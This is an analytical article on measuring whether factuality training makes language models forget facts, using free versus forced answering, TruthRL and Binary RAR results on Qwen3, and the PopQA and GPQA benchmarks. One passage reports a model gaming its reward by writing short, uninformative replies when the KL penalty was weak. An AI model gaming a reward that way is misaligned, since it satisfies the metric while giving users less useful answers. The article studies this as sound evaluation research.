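# Forced-answer tests of whether factuality training makes a language model forget facts

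## Why a lower score does not show that a model has forgotten

Factuality training further trains a finished language model to make fewer false statements. Much of its effect comes from the model abstaining, replying "I don't know" where it used to give a wrong name or date. But the model also starts abstaining on some questions it used to get right, so its share of correct answers can fall, just as it would if the model had forgotten facts. Researchers usually check for forgetting with a forced-answer test, in which they ask the same questions before and after training, rule out "I don't know", and compare accuracy.

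Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions before training, getting 40 right and 60 wrong. After training, it gets 34 right and 16 wrong, and declines to answer the other 50. Wrong answers have fallen by nearly three quarters, as intended, but the model also gives six fewer correct answers.

Training may have damaged the stored facts, so that the model abstains on those six questions because it no longer has a good answer. Or its parameters may hold the facts as before, and training only made the model more likely to decline. In an ordinary model, lost facts would lead to extra wrong answers. But a model that has learned to abstain when unsure will probably also abstain on a question whose answer it has lost, so lost and withheld facts would both show up as declined questions.

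A test can distinguish the two explanations only if it requires the model to answer. This is forced mode, which some papers call no-abstention or best-guess evaluation. In free mode, the model may abstain.

| Explanation | Prediction in free mode | Prediction in forced mode |
|---|---|---|
| Facts lost | Right answers fall from 40 to 34, abstentions rise | Score falls from 40 to about 34, plus any lucky guesses |
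| Facts withheld | Right answers fall from 40 to 34, abstentions rise | Score stays near 40, because about six of the 50 declined questions come out right |

Training could also have a mixed effect. If it erased three of the six facts and left the other three intact but unstated, the forced score would be about 37.

### What free-mode results leave open

R, W and D are the shares of questions that the model gets right, gets wrong and declines in free mode, so R + W + D = 1. Coverage, the share of questions the model chooses to answer, is R + W. Attempted accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct, is R/(R + W). For short questions, the hallucination rate is W. In the example, coverage falls from 100% to 50% and attempted accuracy rises from 40% to 68%. Neither change shows whether the model has forgotten facts, because a model that only got better at choosing which questions to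 answer would produce both.

Forced accuracy, F, is the share of all questions answered correctly in forced mode. If a is the model's accuracy on the declined questions when it has to answer them, then

F = R + D × a

provided the model gives the same answers as before to the questions it was already attempting. (A changed prompt or random sampling can break that proviso, so a careful tester runs forced mode on every question instead of adding up the pieces.)

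Free mode measures R and D but not a, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so forced accuracy could be anything from R to R + D. In the example, that is 34% to 84%. The upper end is implausible, since the trained model would have to get all 50 declined questions right when the untrained one got 40 right out of the whole hundred, but the free-mode figures alone don't rule it out. The range is D wide, so the more a model abstains, the less we can infer from its free-mode score about what it could answer.

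The identity also gives a break-even point. To match its old forced accuracy, the trained model must get a share (old F − R)/D of the declined questions right, which here is 6/50, or 12%.

Real results have the same gap. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning, which gives each reply a numerical reward and makes high-reward replies more likely. They compared their method with several others on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no documents to consult and so had to rely on recall, meaning facts from its parameters. The declined share is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong shares, and the last column applies the bounds.

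| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Possible forced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 | 30.6 to 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.3 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 24.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, no allowance for abstention | 35.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 | 35.3 to 35.5 |
| R-Tuning (fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the target on questions the model never got right) | 14.5 | 21.9 | 63.6 | 14.5 to 78.1 |
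| TruthRL | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 | 24.9 to 91.3 |

Plain fine-tuning and TruthRL produce almost equal shares of right answers, 24.3% and 24.9%, both well below the original model's 30.6%. The plain fine-tuned model never declines, so 24.3% is also its forced accuracy. The original model's forced accuracy was at least 30.6%, so plain fine-tuning lowered it by at least 6.3 points, though this doesn't show whether the facts are gone or only harder to reach. We can't tell whether TruthRL lowered forced accuracy at all, because the TruthRL model would reach 30.6% by getting only 8.6% of its declined questions right. The original model declined some questions too, and if it would have got a tenth of those right, the requirement rises to about 12%. R-Tuning would need at least 25%, which is high for questions that the model declined, but the free-mode figures can't rule that out either.

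Wei and colleagues argue that their model abstains because it can detect which questions are beyond its knowledge, not because it has become more cautious overall. Part of their evidence is a set of hard questions that almost no method answers correctly. A Llama model trained with TruthRL, this time with retrieved documents, abstained on 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the competing methods mostly produced errors. This is decent evidence that the model abstains on the right questions, but it has no bearing on forgetting, because there were hardly any correct answers to lose.

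### Why factuality training raises abstention

Suppose the model would answer a given question correctly with probability p. Whether abstaining earns a higher expected reward than answering depends on the reward scheme, and the result is different under each of three schemes in current use.

| Reward scheme | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Average reward for answering | Abstaining pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
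| Credit only for a correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | p | never |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2p − 1 | p is below 1/2 |
| Credit for any reply without an error | 1 | 1 | 0 | p | p is below 1 |

When a test gives credit only for correct answers, a guess has some chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. In their example of two models that differ only in how they respond when unsure, the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that signals uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, so a model that learns to abstain will tend to score lower on them even if its knowledge is unchanged.

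The scheme affects training as well as grading. Wei and colleagues tried a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, which ranks replies the same way as giving credit only for correct answers. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero.

TruthRL in its standard form gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which beats abstaining only if p is above one half. Kalai and colleagues give the general rule that if a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p exceeds t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to t = 0.5, and a penalty of 9 to t = 0.9.

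The training algorithm reaches this rule by drawing a group of G replies to the same question, comparing each reply's reward with the group average, and making the above-average replies more likely. A correct reply earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 0, so a group with c correct and w wrong replies has an average reward of (c − w)/G. An abstention is therefore above average exactly when wrong replies outnumber correct ones.

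Suppose a model has a 12% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly. If it answers them all, it gets about six right and 44 wrong. Under the penalty for errors, it does better by declining all 50. Its score then loses the six correct answers from the opening example, even though its chance of producing them has not changed.

Wei and colleagues also trained a Llama model with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, which by the same arithmetic moves the break-even probability to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, and their reported scores imply that it got 57.7%, 56.6% and 50.5% right. Only the reward for abstaining changed between the runs at 0 and +0.5, yet the share of questions answered correctly fell by about six percentage points. Forgetting is an unconvincing explanation for that drop, particularly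 when the model could use the retrieved documents.

Giving full credit to any reply without an error seems riskier. Answering earns p on average, where p is the chance of being right, while abstaining always earns 1, so a model trained to maximize this reward alone would decline every question it might get wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme in its method, Binary RAR, but limits the risk with a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's replies drift from those of the original.

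A simplified calculation shows how the charge changes things. Let β be its strength, and suppose training can alter only how often the model abstains, leaving its answers alone. The best trade between reward and charge then satisfies

log-odds of abstaining = original log-odds + (1 − p)/β

If the original model abstains 5% of the time and β is 0.25, abstention rises to about 7% on a question the model gets right nine times in ten, and to about 66% on one it gets right one time in ten. So the model keeps most of its confident answers and withdraws most of the doubtful ones, without any fixed threshold. (Real training stops well before it reaches an optimum of this kind, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect and not to its size.)

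This makes it likely that a model trained with a reward that favours abstention scores lower because it is withholding answers it knows. But it doesn't make it unlikely that the model has also forgotten some facts, because training changes the same parameters that store them, and once the model stops answering a question, the reward no longer reinforces the correct answer.

### Free and forced report in human memory

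Psychologists faced this problem earlier, when testing people's memory. A witness who says "I don't remember" may have lost the memory, or may have it but not trust it enough to report it. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, separated the two by comparing free report, where people may skip questions, with forced report, where they must answer all of them. They scored quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly, and accuracy, the share of given answers that were correct. In the notation above, quantity in free report is R and accuracy is attempted accuracy. Under forced report, the two scores are equal.

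In Koriat and Goldsmith's model of remembering, a question brings a best candidate answer to mind. The person judges how likely it is to be correct and reports it if that likelihood clears a threshold, which depends on the reward for right answers and the penalty for wrong ones. Forced report amounts to setting the threshold at zero. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore treat the forced score as the measure of what the person has retained, while the free score also depends on how well people judge their own answers and how cautious they are.

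In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a 60-question general-knowledge test. Some had to produce the answers and others chose from five options. Everyone answered every question, then immediately retook the test with permission to skip. This time a correct answer earned one shekel, a skipped question cost nothing, and a wrong answer cost one shekel for some students and ten for others. With the one-shekel fine, the payoffs match the TruthRL reward, and the break-even is 0.5. The ten-shekel fine raises the break-even to 10/11, or about 0.91. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students actually used thresholds of 0.61 and 0.84 on average, so the larger fine raised their threshold, but by less than the break-even rose.

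After adjustment for the groups' different scores on the forced round, accuracy on the questions answered was 81.4% under the small fine and 88.7% under the large one. The share of all questions answered correctly was lower under the large fine, at 39.1% compared with 44.6%. Forgetting cannot explain this difference of 5.5 percentage points, since a larger fine does not erase anyone's general knowledge.

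Only 1.1% of the students' answers changed between the two rounds, so the identity's assumption that answers stay the same held almost perfectly. We cannot assume that a language model's answers would be as stable. The students also had the same memories in both rounds, whereas factuality training changes the model between tests. Comparing a trained model's free and forced scores shows how much it withholds, but finding out whether it has forgotten anything also requires a forced score from before training.

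A second experiment, with 30 participants and 90 questions, shows that free report can be a poor measure of memory. On ordinary questions, when people were free to skip, they correctly answered 22.3% of the full set, and 75.0% of the answers they gave were correct. Given only those figures, the forced score could have been anything from 22.3% to about 93%. It was 27.9%, so people were right on roughly 8% of the questions they had skipped.

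Koriat and Goldsmith also included deceptive questions, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with "Sydney". They matched these with a mixture of ordinary and very hard questions. Under forced report, which measured retention, people did about equally well on both sets, getting 11.8% of the deceptive questions and 11.2% of the mixture right. But in free report, 63.0% of the answers they gave to the mixture were correct, compared with 21.0% for the deceptive questions, where confidence was almost useless as a sign of being right.

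## A worked case: Qwen3 before and after Binary RAR training

Chen and colleagues ran a forced-answer test on Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models from Alibaba, before and after training it with Binary RAR. They mainly used Qwen3-8B and repeated the work on the smaller Qwen3-4B. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer more than half the questions on one of two tests. When it had to answer all of them, it scored almost exactly the same as before training.

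### How the training works

RAR stands for retrieval-augmented reward. The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to pick out the prompts that call for checkable facts. They then ran a Google search for each prompt, saved up to ten web pages, and discarded any prompt with fewer than three reliable documents.

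At each training step, the model writes eight replies to each of 16 prompts. The verifier, a second model called Qwen3-32B, checks each reply against eight passages from the saved pages. The reward is 1 if nothing in the passages contradicts the reply and 0 if anything does, even if the rest of the reply is right. A typical run lasts about 2,000 steps, or roughly 256,000 replies.

The verifier is instructed not to count omissions as errors, so "I don't know" earns the full reward. It is also instructed to pass claims that the retrieved passages neither support nor contradict, so a false statement can earn a reward of 1 if the search missed the relevant fact. In their first abstract, Chen and colleagues wrote that only entirely correct output earns the reward. Their ICML 2026 abstract describes the condition more exactly, requiring that the reply not contradict the retrieved evidence.

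Only the verifier reads the documents, and the model in training never sees the right answer. The model can therefore learn to produce facts more often if it already produces them sometimes, but it has little opportunity to learn new ones, so a large rise in recall in the forced scores would be a surprise.

When the KL penalty for drifting from the original replies had a strength β of 0.001, the model earned reward by writing short, uninformative replies. Its replies stayed informative when β was 0.003.

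Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that the method leaves good replies alone. They show that it lowers the probability of replies that contain errors while preserving the distribution of error-free replies. The result follows from the form of the penalty. At the best possible trade between reward r and penalty, the trained model's probability for each reply is

new probability = original probability × e^(r/β) / Z

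where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since r is either 0 or 1, every error-free reply gets multiplied by the same factor. Take a question that the original model answers correctly 30% of the time, declines 10% of the time and gets wrong 60% of the time, and choose β so that e^(1/β) is 6. The weights become 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and dividing by their total of 3 gives 60% correct, 20% declined and 20% wrong. Correct answers were three times as common as abstentions before, and they still are.

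In this ideal case, a correct answer never becomes less likely, because the common factor is never below 1. That would rule out forgetting, at least on the training questions. But the theorem describes an optimum, and it covers only questions for which the verifier's reward was available and accurate. On new questions the model has to rely on its own confidence, and the test results show that it sometimes abstains where it would have answered correctly.

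### What the trained model declined

Chen and colleagues used two sets of questions, PopQA and GPQA. PopQA has short questions about people, places and works of varying fame, which the model must answer without a list of options. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by experts. Chen and colleagues sorted the model's free-mode replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and scored its forced-mode replies by accuracy. GPT-4.1 judged whether the PopQA answers were right.

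The Binary RAR paper uses free mode to measure hallucination and forced mode to measure general ability, so it reports the two sets of results in separate tables, alongside other results. To combine them, we first have to reconstruct the free-mode outcomes.

After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and got 26.8% wrong. The share it got right is therefore

100 − 55.2 − 26.8 = 18.0%

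As a check, 18.0 out of the 44.8 that it attempted is 40.2%, which agrees with the attempted accuracy that Chen and colleagues report.

Calculating the original model's results takes one more step. It got 71.2% of all questions wrong, and its attempted accuracy was 22.3%, so 77.7% of its attempts were wrong. Its coverage was therefore 71.2/0.777, or about 91.6%. Subtracting the wrong answers leaves 20.4% right, and it declined the remaining 8.4%. The same arithmetic works for GPQA, starting from 50.0% wrong and 49.4% attempted accuracy before training, and 28.3% wrong and 27.5% declined after it.

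| Qwen3-8B | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Attempted accuracy (%) | Forced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 40.2 | 20.6 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 49.4 | 48.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 60.9 | 48.8 |

The free-mode share of right answers fell by 2.4 percentage points on PopQA and 4.6 on GPQA, or about 12% and 9% of the starting scores. These losses are small compared with the rise in abstention, because the model mostly declined questions it had been getting wrong. On PopQA, abstention rose by 46.8 points. If the model had picked the extra questions to decline at random from those it used to attempt, it would have been right on 22.3% of them and lost about 10.4 points of correct answers instead of 2.4. On GPQA, it would have lost about 13 points instead of 4.6.

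(These are net changes. Some questions may have gone from wrong to right while others went from right to declined, and the totals can't show that.)

Chen and colleagues first summarized these results as "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA. Those figures are percentage-point drops, from 71.2% to 26.8% and from 50.0% to 28.3%. Most readers will take "fewer" to mean a relative reduction, which would be 62% and 43%, so the summary makes the method sound less effective than it was. The figures are easy to misread because the same abstract also gives a 39.3% cut in hallucination for long replies, which is a relative reduction, from an average rate of 61.9% to 37.5%.

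The ICML abstract replaces the two figures with a single reduction of 54.4% in short-form hallucination for Qwen3-8B. In the October 2025 results, the average wrong rate across PopQA and GPQA fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, a relative drop of about 54.5%, which matches the new figure to within rounding. Chen and colleagues seem to have changed how they express the result but not the underlying numbers.

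### What happened when it had to answer

When Qwen3 had to answer every question, its accuracy went from 20.2% before training to 20.6% after on PopQA, and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that the trained model abstains because it is better at recognizing which questions it can answer, not because it has forgotten facts.

If the 2.4 points of right answers missing on PopQA after training were lost facts, the forced score should be about 18.0%, plus any lucky guesses. If the model still had those answers and was withholding them, the score should be about 20.4%. The observed score was 20.6%, which fits withholding better. To reach that score from 18.0%, the trained model had to correctly answer only about 5% of the questions it had declined, which is plausible for questions it was likely to get wrong.

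The gap between the two predictions is narrow, though. Chen and colleagues report every share of the full PopQA set as a multiple of 0.2%, which is what a sample of 500 questions would give, so 2.4 points is probably only a dozen questions. On GPQA, a model can make up for missing facts by choosing well among the options or guessing luckily, so the level score there is weaker evidence about facts.

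Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 20.4% on PopQA when it was free to abstain and 20.2% when it had to answer. On GPQA it scored 48.8% and 48.2%. If its answers had stayed the same, the forced score would have been at least as high as the other, by the identity F = R + D × a. Some answers that were right when the model could abstain must therefore have become wrong when it had to answer, so the identity holds only roughly for the original model.

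The differences between modes are 0.2 and 0.6 points, and the gains after training are 0.4 and 0.6, so the gains are not good evidence of improved recall. Chen and colleagues describe the scores as maintained or slightly improved, but the numbers support only "maintained".

Their conclusion also contains two claims that need different evidence. The forced scores support the claim that the model has not lost many facts. They don't measure whether it has a better sense of its own knowledge, since a model that declined questions at random could have exactly the same forced score. The evidence for that second claim is that attempted accuracy in free mode rose by about 18 points on PopQA and 11.5 on GPQA, while the model gave up few right answers.

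Longer replies also suggest that training did not badly damage what the model could recall about people. Chen and colleagues asked the model for biographies and counted the separate factual claims in each. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 before training to 13.6 after, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the drop came from claims not counted as correct, which fell from 21.2 to 5.0 per biography. I put less weight on this result than on PopQA, because the model chooses what to include in a biography and could replace a lost fact with another that it still had.

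### The other training methods and the smaller model

Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on four other training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the better reply of a pair. For both, they chose the replies using VeriScore, which breaks a reply into claims and counts how many have support in search results. The other two use reinforcement learning, one with VeriScore as a continuous reward and the other with a judge model's rating of general quality.

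The table sets each model's wrong answers in free mode beside its forced accuracy.

| Model and training | PopQA wrong, free (%) | PopQA forced accuracy (%) | GPQA wrong, free (%) | GPQA forced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 71.2 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| SFT | 70.4 | 20.4 | 50.0 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 65.2 | 18.6 | 49.1 | 47.5 |
| Judge reward | 68.8 | 19.2 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 43.6 | 19.6 | 41.1 | 47.7 |
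| Binary RAR | 26.8 | 20.6 | 28.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 82.2 | 16.4 | 55.1 | 44.2 |
| SFT | 83.8 | 15.2 | 54.7 | 43.5 |
| DPO | 82.6 | 15.8 | 54.5 | 44.0 |
| Judge reward | 80.4 | 16.0 | 54.0 | 43.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 73.0 | 15.4 | 51.3 | 40.8 |
| Binary RAR | 46.6 | 16.4 | 37.3 | 42.6 |

Chen and colleagues cite only the two Qwen3-8B scores when they discuss whether the model has retained its knowledge. The smaller model's results are more mixed. Its forced accuracy on PopQA is 16.4% both before and after Binary RAR, but on GPQA it falls from 44.2% to 42.6%. That 1.6-point drop may well be chance, but a reader who accepts the larger model's 0.6-point gain as a sign of retained knowledge should also count the smaller model's loss. The four comparisons for Binary RAR show two small rises, one tie and one somewhat larger fall, which is compatible with either no loss of knowledge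 or a small one.

The other methods did slightly worse. Of their sixteen forced scores, fourteen are below the original model's, mostly by a point or less. Both exceptions are from the larger model. It gained 0.2 points on PopQA with SFT, and with the judge reward it gained 4 points on GPQA without any training aimed at facts. But the fourteen drops aren't independent evidence, because the methods share four starting scores. For example, if the original Qwen3-4B scored high on GPQA by chance, every method would look harmful there, including Binary RAR.

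We can also use the table to estimate how often the other models abstained. The share of questions a model answers correctly in free mode is usually close to its forced accuracy, so we can estimate the share it declined by subtracting its forced accuracy and its share of wrong answers in free mode from 100%. For the original Qwen3-8B on PopQA, this gives 8.6%, and the true figure is 8.4%. After Binary RAR, it gives 52.6% on PopQA (the true figure is 55.2%) and 22.9% on GPQA (the true figure is 27.5%). The estimate is too low when a model withholds right answers, but it is good enough for a comparison.

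By this estimate, the VeriScore reward made the larger model decline around 37% of PopQA questions, and its forced accuracy fell by 0.6 points. DPO made it decline only about 16%, and its forced accuracy fell by 1.6. On GPQA, the smaller model declined about 8% of questions after VeriScore training and lost 3.4 points, while after Binary RAR it declined about 20% and lost 1.6. If saying "I don't know" more often went along with forgetting, the models that abstain most should have the largest forced losses, and they don't. (Nobody should lean hard on a pattern across so few models, particularly since the VeriScore runs were half as long.)

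### The stopping rule

Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of their ten utility benchmarks fell by more than 10%. The benchmarks cover instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, coding and knowledge, and the two knowledge benchmarks are the forced-answer versions of PopQA and GPQA. Chen and colleagues therefore used the same scores to help decide when to stop training and as evidence that training had done no harm.

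A method could steadily erase facts and, if it ran to the end, reduce a model's forced accuracy by a third. Under the rule, training stops when the drop passes a tenth. A tester who publishes the last model from before that point will report a small drop, or none if the erasure began late, and the method will look safe. The forced score is accurate for the model the tester kept, but it doesn't show what more training would have done.

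If the 10% is relative, the limits for Qwen3-8B were about 18.2% on PopQA and 43.4% on GPQA. On PopQA that is almost exactly where the forgetting explanation puts the forced score, at 18.0% plus lucky guesses. So the rule would have tended to screen out the very result that would have counted as forgetting. (If the 10% means percentage points, the limits were 10.2% and 38.2%, and the rule would have allowed a far larger loss to show.)

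The rule probably had little effect on the published Binary RAR result. Binary RAR runs typically went the full 2,000 steps, and no final score was close to the limit. The largest relative fall across all ten benchmarks and both model sizes was about 4%, when Qwen3-8B went from 18.7 to 17.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality. The rule also allowed the forced PopQA score to fall as low as 18.2%, but the model finished at 20.6%, so the rule alone doesn't explain why that score stayed level.

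The rule also did not keep every published model within bounds. Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore runs at 1,000 steps to prevent damage to the utility benchmarks, but the larger model's score on AlpacaEval, another test of chat quality, still fell from 54.7 to 42.2, a loss of 12.5 points, or 23%. Either they applied the rule less strictly to the comparison methods, or a benchmark score can drop sharply between checks.

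The choice of β involves a similar selection. Chen and colleagues compared penalty strengths on both hallucination and utility, and the weak penalty did badly because it made replies uninformative. The forced scores therefore describe Binary RAR at a setting already found to do little harm to utility. A laboratory that used the same reward with a weaker penalty or longer training couldn't assume that its model would keep its facts.

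A tester can easily avoid this problem by using one set of factual questions to decide when to stop training and a separate set, not used for any training decision, to measure forgetting. It would also help to publish forced accuracy at regular intervals during training, including for runs that the stopping rule ended early. A score that stays flat for 2,000 steps is better evidence against forgetting than a single unchanged score at the end. If the score does fall, the curve gives some idea of how much training the model can take before accuracy drops.

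## Choosing the questions: PopQA, GPQA and the alternatives

Researchers designed most published sets of factual questions to rank models against one another. A ranking test works best when even the strongest models get many questions wrong. A retention test checks whether a model has forgotten facts during training, so it needs questions that the model could answer before that training.

### What a retention test needs

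The most useful questions are those that the original model often, but not always, answers correctly. Suppose training weakens every fact equally, halving the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy on a question that the model used to get right 98% of the time drops to about 96%, and accuracy of 2% drops to 1%, but accuracy of 70% drops to 54%. A test made up of very easy and very hard questions would therefore miss most of the damage, because of what researchers call ceiling and floor effects.

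Each question should also have a single short correct answer, such as a name or a year. If several answers are correct, the model may switch from one in the answer key to one missing from it, which would look like forgetting.

The questions shouldn't overlap with the data used for factuality training. If that training repeats the facts in the test, the model may keep those and lose others. A tester can search the training prompts and documents for the subject of each test question and drop any matches. Some newer question sets make this check easier. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides information about contamination risk with its 1,200 questions, but many of them are questions a model should decline to answer, so they are a poor source of known facts.

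(Overlap with the text that the model originally learned from is less of a worry than it would be in a ranking test. The original and trained models both started from that text, and it's where the facts came from.)

Finally, the test needs enough questions that the original model answers correctly. If the model scores 20% on 500 questions, only about 100 of them can show a loss.

### PopQA

Mallen, Asai and colleagues built PopQA to find out which facts language models memorize (*When Not to Trust Language Models*, 2022). It has 14,282 questions, all generated from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, the triple (Zijah Sokolović, place of birth, Sarajevo) becomes "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?"

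Mallen and colleagues wrote a question template for each of 16 relations. Six cover creative works (author, composer, director, genre, producer and screenwriter), and five cover people (father, mother, occupation, place of birth and religion). The other five are capital, "capital of", colour, country and sport.

The answer key includes every object that Wikidata links to the subject by the relation in question, so a film with two listed directors has two correct answers. In the original grading, a reply is correct if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer. The released data includes aliases, or other names for the same thing, so that a reply of "USA" is correct when the answer is "United States".

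PopQA measures a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, as a rough guide to how often people discuss it on the web. Mallen and colleagues sampled popular subjects more heavily, because otherwise nearly all the questions would have been about obscure ones. They also capped each relation at 2,000 questions. A PopQA score therefore does not estimate the share of all Wikidata facts that a model knows.

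#### Why small models score near 20%

Even with this weighting, many of the subjects are too obscure for a small model to know much about. Mallen and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly and GPT-Neo 20B, a smaller open model, answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the two models scored 19% and 16%, and a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%. By subtraction, GPT-3 got about 41% of the remaining questions right and GPT-Neo 20B about 29%, so the larger model's advantage was mostly in facts about well-known subjects.

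Before training, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B score 20.2% and 16.4% on PopQA when forced to answer, which is about what we'd expect from this pattern. The model was already getting roughly four in five questions wrong, so those questions can't reveal a loss.

Some correct answers are no use either, because the model could forget the subject completely and still guess them. The name of a person or place often gives away the country, and a model that answers "red" to every question about colour will sometimes be right. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on relations such as country and sport was often high but depended little on the subject's popularity, which suggests that the models were guessing.

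Together these effects make PopQA rather insensitive to forgetting. If a model gets 20% of the questions right and forgets a tenth of what it knows, its score falls by 2 points. If a quarter of its correct answers are guesses of this kind, its score falls by only 1.5 points.

#### Splitting the results by popularity

An overall score can also hide losses among obscure facts. Suppose a test has 100 questions on well-known subjects and 400 on obscure ones, and the model gets 60 of the first group and 40 of the second right, for a score of 20%. If after training it gets ten more of the well-known questions right but has lost ten of the obscure facts, its score is still 20%, even though it has lost a quarter of the obscure facts it knew.

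A tester should therefore report forced accuracy separately for several bands of popularity. The bands need a similar mix of relations, because otherwise a difference in accuracy between popular and obscure subjects may come from a difference between types of subject, such as films and countries. Mallen and colleagues dealt with this in part of their analysis by measuring each subject's popularity relative to other subjects with the same relation. The simplest way to deal with guessing is to report the guessable relations separately or leave them out.

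#### Ambiguous and outdated answers

PopQA questions identify their subjects only by name, and many subjects share their name with others. "In what country is Pierre?" refers to the capital of South Dakota, so GPT-3 was marked wrong for answering France. The accepted answer to "What is Michael Shelley's occupation?" is singer-songwriter, but another Michael Shelley is an applied mathematician. If training made a model answer about the mathematician instead, it would seem to have forgotten the singer-songwriter's occupation, even though it might still be able to give both men's occupations.

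The answer key can also be incomplete. GPT-3, given a retrieved document, answered that Elizabeth Avellan produced the film *The Faculty*. She did produce it, together with Robert Rodriguez, but the answer got no credit because the key lists only Rodriguez.

Some answers will have gone out of date since 2022. Parents, birthplaces and film directors don't change, but people change occupations and countries occasionally move their capitals. If the answer key is wrong or outdated, the model usually loses the same point before and after training, so the question is uninformative but doesn't bias the result. It can bias the result if training changes which of two defensible answers the model gives. It's safest to remove questions whose subject shares a name with another Wikidata entry, and to check the less stable relations against current data.

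### GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 questions that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, according to the benchmark directory Steel.dev. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes that they later recognized. Skilled non-experts got only 34%, even with more than half an hour on the web.

Besides this main set, GPQA has a larger Extended set and a subset of 198 questions known as Diamond. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, explains that Diamond contains questions that the expert checkers got right and that at most one of three non-experts did. LabIndex, another benchmark directory, gives an expert score of 81.3% on Diamond. (Some leaderboards quote the 65% figure for Diamond, which makes a model's lead over the experts look larger than it is.)

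Chen and colleagues probably used GPQA's 448-question main set in their Qwen3 tests. Every share of wrong answers they report for GPQA in free mode matches a whole number of questions out of 448. The 0.6-point rise in forced accuracy for Qwen3-8B would then be about three questions.

#### Recall mixed with reasoning

Vals AI describes GPQA questions as requiring deep understanding and reasoning rather than factual recall. A chemistry question might require knowing how a reagent behaves and then working through several steps of a synthesis. If the model's reasoning improves during training, that improvement can make up for lost facts.

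Suppose every question needs one fact and one chain of reasoning. The model knows the fact 80% of the time and reasons correctly 60% of the time, so it works out 48% of the answers. After training, it knows the fact 75% of the time and reasons correctly 64% of the time, which again gives 48%. The score is the same even though the model has lost one in sixteen of the facts it knew.

Something like this may have happened when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the judge reward, since the model's score rose 4 points on GPQA but fell 1 point on PopQA. A fall on GPQA is just as hard to interpret, because worse reasoning could cause it even if the model had forgotten no facts.

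#### Correcting for guesses

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing can expect a score of about 25%. Let A be the model's accuracy and K the share of questions whose answers it knows. If it guesses blindly on the rest, a quarter of those guesses will be right:

A = K + (1 − K)/4

Solving for K gives the usual correction for guessing:

K = (A − 1/4)/(3/4)

| Who answered | Accuracy A (%) | Corrected score K (%) |
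|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts | 34.0 | 12.0 |
| Experts | 65.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, before Binary RAR | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, after Binary RAR | 48.8 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, before Binary RAR | 44.2 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after Binary RAR | 42.6 | 23.5 |

By this formula, about 17 of Qwen3-8B's original 48 points came from lucky guesses. Each point of lost knowledge lowers the score by only 0.75 points, because the model still guesses a quarter of the lost answers correctly. If Qwen3-8B lost 4 points of knowledge, its score would fall by 3. The correction turns those 3 points back into 4 but enlarges the chance variation by the same factor, so it doesn't make the test more sensitive.

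The corrected figures assume blind guessing, which is rarely quite true, because a model that doesn't know the answer can often rule out an option or two. If Qwen3-8B could eliminate one wrong option on every question it didn't know, it would guess correctly a third of the time, and K before training would be about 22% rather than 31%.

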